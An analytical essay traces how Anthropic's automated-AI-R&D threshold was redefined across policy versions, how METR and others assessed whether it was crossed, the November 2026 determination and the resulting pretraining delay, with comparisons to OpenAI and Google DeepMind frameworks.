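Version 2.1 of the policy, from March 2025, had two AI R&D levels. A model reached the lower one if it could do all the work of an entry-level researcher working remotely for Anthropic. It reached the upper one if it could cause a dramatic acceleration, defined as two years of progress in one year, measured against the average pace from 2018 to early 2024. Anthropic roughly estimated that effective compute had grown 35-fold a year over that period, so it set the upper level at about 1,000-fold growth in effective compute in a year.

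At the lower level, Anthropic had to protect the model's weights to the ASL-3 standard. It also had to write a case identifying the main risks from the model pursuing misaligned goals and explaining how it had reduced them. The upper level required at least ASL-4 security.

On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not reach the lower level. It added that ruling out that level was becoming "increasingly difficult" and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), the judgement rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. People who use Claude all day can tell whether it helps them, but they have to guess whether it could do a colleague's whole job. METR's earlier research had shown that well-calibrated answers to such surveys are hard to get.

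The policy then in force required Anthropic to rule out the threshold, and sixteen opinions are a thin basis for doing so. But crossing it would have changed little. The company already had ASL-3 security, and when it launched Claude Opus 4.5 it had promised a report on sabotage risks for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable. It published the report for Opus 4.6 with the announcement. Readers therefore got much of what the lower level would have required, without Anthropic having to settle whether the model could replace a junior researcher. It is much easier to judge whether a model is clearly more capable than the last one.

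Anthropic's first Risk Report, also from February, argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. METR (2026) reviewed that argument in May and did not think the report adequately supported it. One of METR's objections was that AI could substantially speed up research long before it automated all of it.

### What each rewording did to the threshold

Version 3.0 dropped the entry-level researcher criterion two weeks after the announcement about Opus 4.6. By version 3.1, a company could reach the threshold by full automation only if its models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, which is far harder than replacing one junior employee. It could also still reach the threshold through dramatic acceleration, which Anthropic kept redefining.

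| Version | What counts as a dramatic acceleration | Effect of the change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2.1, March 2025 | Two years of progress at the 2018 to 2024 pace in one year | |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Much the same, but worded so that it could also mean doubling researchers' productivity | Much easier to reach on the productivity reading |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Double the rate of progress that Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI | Harder than the productivity reading; otherwise it depends on how fast research would now go without AI |
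| 3.4, July 2026 | Double that rate, and also double the fastest extended rate seen without such help | Harder |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) includes a worked example of doubling the rate at which effective compute grows. If compute grows threefold in a year and algorithms become three times as efficient, effective compute grows 3 × 3 = 9-fold. Doubling the rate fits two such years into one, which gives 9 × 9 = 81-fold growth. Reading "double" as twice the yearly gain would give only 18-fold. The ninefold baseline is only an illustration, so the example doesn't show that Anthropic lowered the threshold from the earlier 1,000-fold.

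The July revision covers a case in which AI speeds up research while something else slows it down. Suppose progress has never exceeded ninefold a year, and a chip shortage would now cut it to threefold, but AI keeps it at ninefold. Without AI, the same ninefold gain would take two years, so AI has doubled the rate and the company is over the threshold in version 3.1. Under version 3.4, the company would need to reach 81-fold a year, and it is far below that.

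In the changelog for version 3.4, Anthropic explains that progress might continue at the same pace in a case like the chip shortage. It wants the threshold to catch the start of "dramatic recursive self-improvement", which it admits has "proven difficult to operationalize". This is a fair reason to exclude the chip shortage, but a second change in version 3.4 made the threshold harder to reach even without a shortage. In April it was enough that the trend "could lead" to still greater acceleration, but since July Anthropic has had to find that this "seems likely".

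The timing looks suspicious because version 3.4 took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic's next Risk Report assessed its models as they stood one week later. Anthropic still declared the threshold met four months later, though the stricter wording may have delayed that declaration.

### Why doubling progress takes far more than doubling output

In version 3.1 Anthropic ruled out the productivity reading because doubling what goes into research doesn't necessarily double what comes out. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimated how large the difference is. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in its study of Anthropic. Her reasoning is easiest to follow with the numbers from Anthropic's example:

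1. Compute still grows threefold, so 81-fold progress requires a 27-fold gain from better algorithms. That is three years of algorithmic progress in one, since 3 × 3 × 3 = 27. Cotra's own estimate is that algorithmic progress must go two to three times as fast.
2. Researchers need compute to test their ideas. If labour and experimental compute matter equally, and compute doesn't change, the pace rises only with the square root of labour. Tripling it takes nine times the labour, and doubling it takes four times.
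3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so it takes more and more labour to keep up the new pace. After several months of this, Cotra puts the necessary increase at about tenfold.

She calls the estimate very uncertain. It is close to the 12-fold speed-up that Anthropic's staff informally report, but people are poor judges of how much a tool speeds them up, so this agreement only weakly supports the estimate.

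Under the same assumptions, the productivity reading would have set a lower threshold. If AI only doubled researchers' labour, algorithmic progress would be about 1.4 times as fast, and effective compute would grow about 14-fold in a year instead of ninefold, an overall speed-up of 1.2 times. Version 3.0 could therefore have been read as setting the threshold at either a 20% or a 100% acceleration.

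### OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's versions

The High threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's April 2025 framework is closer to the productivity reading. A model reaches it if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. OpenAI must then tighten security. A model reaches Critical if it is a research agent better than human scientists, or if it lets the company produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time needed in 2024 and sustain that pace for several months. OpenAI must then halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

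A fivefold pace is a very high threshold. With Anthropic's baseline of ninefold growth a year, it would mean growth of about 59,000-fold in a year. The threshold would also be met late, as OpenAI acknowledges when it calls it a lagging indicator. OpenAI's example of the time needed for a new generation is four weeks, so if "several months" means three, the company would have built about three generations before it had to stop. Zvi Mowshowitz's 2023 complaint that OpenAI's Critical thresholds were too high applies here too. The other route to Critical might apply sooner, but the framework has no test for a superhuman researcher.

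Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 has one CCL for models that have helped accelerate AI progress "substantially" from historical rates, and another for models that can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI. It gives no figure for "substantially" and doesn't specify which years count as historical. If AI doubled a laboratory's rate of progress, the laboratory would be at Anthropic's threshold and probably past Google DeepMind's first one, but its progress would be less than half as fast as OpenAI's definition of Critical requires.

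### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic published its second Risk Report on 14 August 2026, covering its models as of 15 July. It rated the risk from automated research as low. It acknowledged a considerable speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2", so the speed-up did not meet the threshold. SiliconANGLE reported that the company was "less confident in this assessment" than before. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company's best task-based tests could no longer distinguish between strong models.

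METR also read the private version, which was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate there was just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, used figures from the private version of the risk report to calculate that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. In Anthropic's example, that would mean 76-fold growth in a year, just below the threshold of 81-fold. METR suggested that "roughly 2" would have been more informative than "less than 2". It agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold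 by 15 July. Most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking it had not.

An estimate of 1.97 can't rule out a true value of 2. So under the default in version 2.2 of the policy, which Anthropic abandoned in February, the company would have had to start acting by August at the latest as if it had crossed the threshold. Under version 3.4, the threshold is met only "if we determine" that it is, and Anthropic made that determination nearly three months after it published the report.

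### METR's wider estimate

METR also published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) the same day, based on much closer access. METR staff spent more than eleven weeks at Anthropic, doing the work of about two and a half full-time people. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models for the work.

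METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is an index that combines many benchmark scores into one number.

| What METR measured | Pace compared with the earlier period |
| --- | --- |
| Anthropic's index, October 2025 onwards | 1.9 times, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 |
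| The same index, with other choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| The index with all developers' models included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About twice, though 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise it |

In Anthropic's example, a pace of 1.5 means 27-fold growth in a year and a pace of 2.8 means about 470-fold. The 81-fold threshold is well inside that range, so the index can't show whether Anthropic was above or below it.

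Cotra nevertheless concluded from METR's findings that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Whether she is right depends partly on how one reads the baseline. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If the old pace was 1 and the new pace is 1.9, AI accounts for 0.72 of the increase, and the pace without it would be 1.18. Version 3.4 requires double the rate Anthropic would expect without significant AI help, which would be 2.36. On that reading, the company was clearly short of the threshold and, if AI's share of the acceleration stayed at 80%, would reach it only at a measured pace of about 2.7.

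Cotra compares the new pace only with the past. The policy partly supports this reading because it separately requires that AI plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, which would add very little if Anthropic had already removed every other cause from the comparison. Her reading is also simpler to apply, since nobody can observe how fast Anthropic would be progressing without AI. But it omits one of the two comparisons in the text, and METR's period from March 2024 gives an average pace, while Anthropic specifies the fastest extended pace.

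### What outsiders could check

METR could publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the confidential details could "accelerate other AI developers". The concern is real, because a detailed account of how a laboratory doubled its pace would help others do the same. For the same reason, companies will probably be most reluctant to publish the evidence that they have crossed this threshold.

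As partial protection, METR negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on that material. It also published a table of the evidence it could and couldn't discuss. An earlier METR review had weaker terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed its publication. Anthropic redacted nothing from that review, but the reviewers had seen only the company's internal report.

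The public could at least examine METR's graph of the index. The LessWrong user dprkay (2026) redrew it in *dprkay's Shortform* without METR's trend lines and with different groups of models. The points fitted a sudden jump with the first Mythos model, followed by progress at about 1.6 times the earlier pace. A jump alone would not satisfy Anthropic's definition, because it wouldn't suggest that progress would keep accelerating.

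In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought that the results for public models alone were consistent with a single jump, but that the results were not once METR's unreleased models were included. Including them raised the estimated pace from about 1.7 to 1.9. He also repeated the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the rest of the evidence.

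So outsiders could argue about how fast the index was rising but not about why, because METR's reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI are redacted. The cause matters because Anthropic's definition requires AI to be a plausible one. In September, Anthropic had proposed in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that laboratories publish three figures: the share of research that AI does, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. The first would help show whether AI is the cause, but none of the three measures the rate of progress, which the threshold is about.

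### The determination of 10 November

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and the news came in its prospectus. Zinner compared three versions of the relevant paragraph:

- On 26 October Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened.
- On 2 November it added that this had already occurred in the past. It wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, but that it had not designated any current model as exceeding it.
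- On 10 November it removed the statement about current models. It had now determined that it met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models", and not on what it had observed from current ones.

In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic concluded that the model had not yet reached the threshold, but called this judgement uncertain. Outside testing by METR (2026) supports that conclusion for the first route to the threshold. METR judged the model a substantial improvement on tasks with checkable answers, but thought it was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research.

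As Zinner points out, the two statements are compatible, because one is about a model and the other is about where the company's research is heading. The policy allows Anthropic to meet the threshold when it can "observe or expect" a doubling. This is sensible because benchmarks measure finished models, so by the time they show an acceleration, the research behind it is already months old. Anthropic cautioned that much of its evidence came from such lagging indicators.

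But an expected acceleration is even harder for outsiders to check than a measured one. The filing doesn't identify the future models or give the size or timing of the acceleration Anthropic expects from them. METR lists forecasts for future models among the material it couldn't describe because of the redactions. Nobody outside the company can tell whether the determination should have come in July, on 10 November, or later.

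The policy sets no deadline for making a determination once the evidence is close. The prospectus may have forced Anthropic to make one, since a company that hides a known risk from investors can expect to be sued. Zinner found no separate announcement of the determination in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

### What the determination required

Anthropic's strongest duties in version 3.4 depend on whether it has a "highly capable" model, which it defines as one that "crosses the threshold for automated AI R&D". On 10 November the company had met the threshold because of its pace and its expectations, but it said its newest model had not crossed it, so the determination had little immediate effect.

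| Duty in version 3.4 | When it applies | After 10 November |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outside review of a Risk Report | The report covers a highly capable model and has significant redactions | Not yet due |
| Delay while Anthropic leads | It has or will "imminently develop" a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Possible, but only with that evidence |
| Delay to match careful competitors | Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or soon to have one, can argue that catastrophic risk is contained | Possible, but only with that evidence |
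| Security research, logging of AI development, alignment tests, better jailbreak testing | Listed as the company's plan at this threshold | No new deadline |
| Risk Reports every three to six months | Always | Next one due by mid-February 2027 |

The outside review is the most concrete of these. It is required only if the next Risk Report covers a highly capable model and has significant redactions. At least one independent reviewer must then receive a nearly complete copy. The Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the choice of reviewer, and Anthropic must ask for public comments within 30 days. Anthropic decides whether a model is highly capable, and the chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the trust decides whether the redactions are significant. At least 200 employees see the unredacted report and can object.

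Anthropic's definition of highly capable models refers to a conclusion about a model, and Anthropic had just published the opposite conclusion about Mythos 5.2. Its statement that the threshold "is intended to reflect" this definition could support a broader reading, in which perhaps any company that meets the threshold has a highly capable model. It would be odd for a company to double its rate of progress by using AI if none of its models counted as highly capable. Even on the broader reading, the review would begin only with the next report. METR had already reviewed parts of the first two reports without any such duty.

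Only the delay clauses have much force, and the first covers a model that Anthropic will soon develop. The determination may well have satisfied that part of the condition. The part about competitors is harder to satisfy, because OpenAI had announced two months earlier that it had built an automated research intern.

The policy's table of thresholds also lists ambitious security research, an "eyes on everything" record of AI development, and systematic tests of Claude's alignment. According to a footnote, the column summarizes commitments made elsewhere and adds no new ones. Many of these are goals in the Frontier Safety Roadmap that Anthropic was already working towards. The next Risk Report must discuss whether Anthropic believes it has crossed the threshold, as every Risk Report must.

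In the filing, Anthropic said it was still "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold. Version 2.1 required ASL-4 security at its upper level, but version 3.4 only recommends comparable measures to the whole industry.

### The delay announced on 30 November

Twenty days after the determination, Anthropic slowed down. Amodei called the steps "voluntary and unilateral" and presented them as a first attempt to follow the principles he was proposing for legislation. The determination therefore did not require them.

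News reports disagreed about what Anthropic had stopped. Eadicicco reported a pause in the general release of new advanced models, and Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, also described a pause in release. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) described a delay in training. A pause in releases would hold back models that Anthropic had already trained, while a delay in training affects only the next model and postpones its release.

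The training delay is the better documented of the two. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic delayed the start of pretraining from November to January to improve the security of its weights and "the quality of its alignment". Current models stayed available. Anthropic also reassigned more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to projects that included alignment. Amodei said that no specific incident had prompted the delay.

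The determination may still have influenced the decision. The policy calls for better security and alignment at this threshold, and the 14-day wait before using a new model to improve later ones addresses the same danger. Nolan notes another pressure on Anthropic, mounting criticism from AI safety advocates who had once been close allies. She reports that the company's shares jumped on the news, so investors did not punish it for waiting, at least in the short run.

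If the clause for a company in the lead had applied, Anthropic would have had to delay until it had a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained, or until it no longer believed it had a significant lead. The voluntary delay instead runs until January. According to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026), Amodei said he could extend it if he was not satisfied with the company's progress by then.
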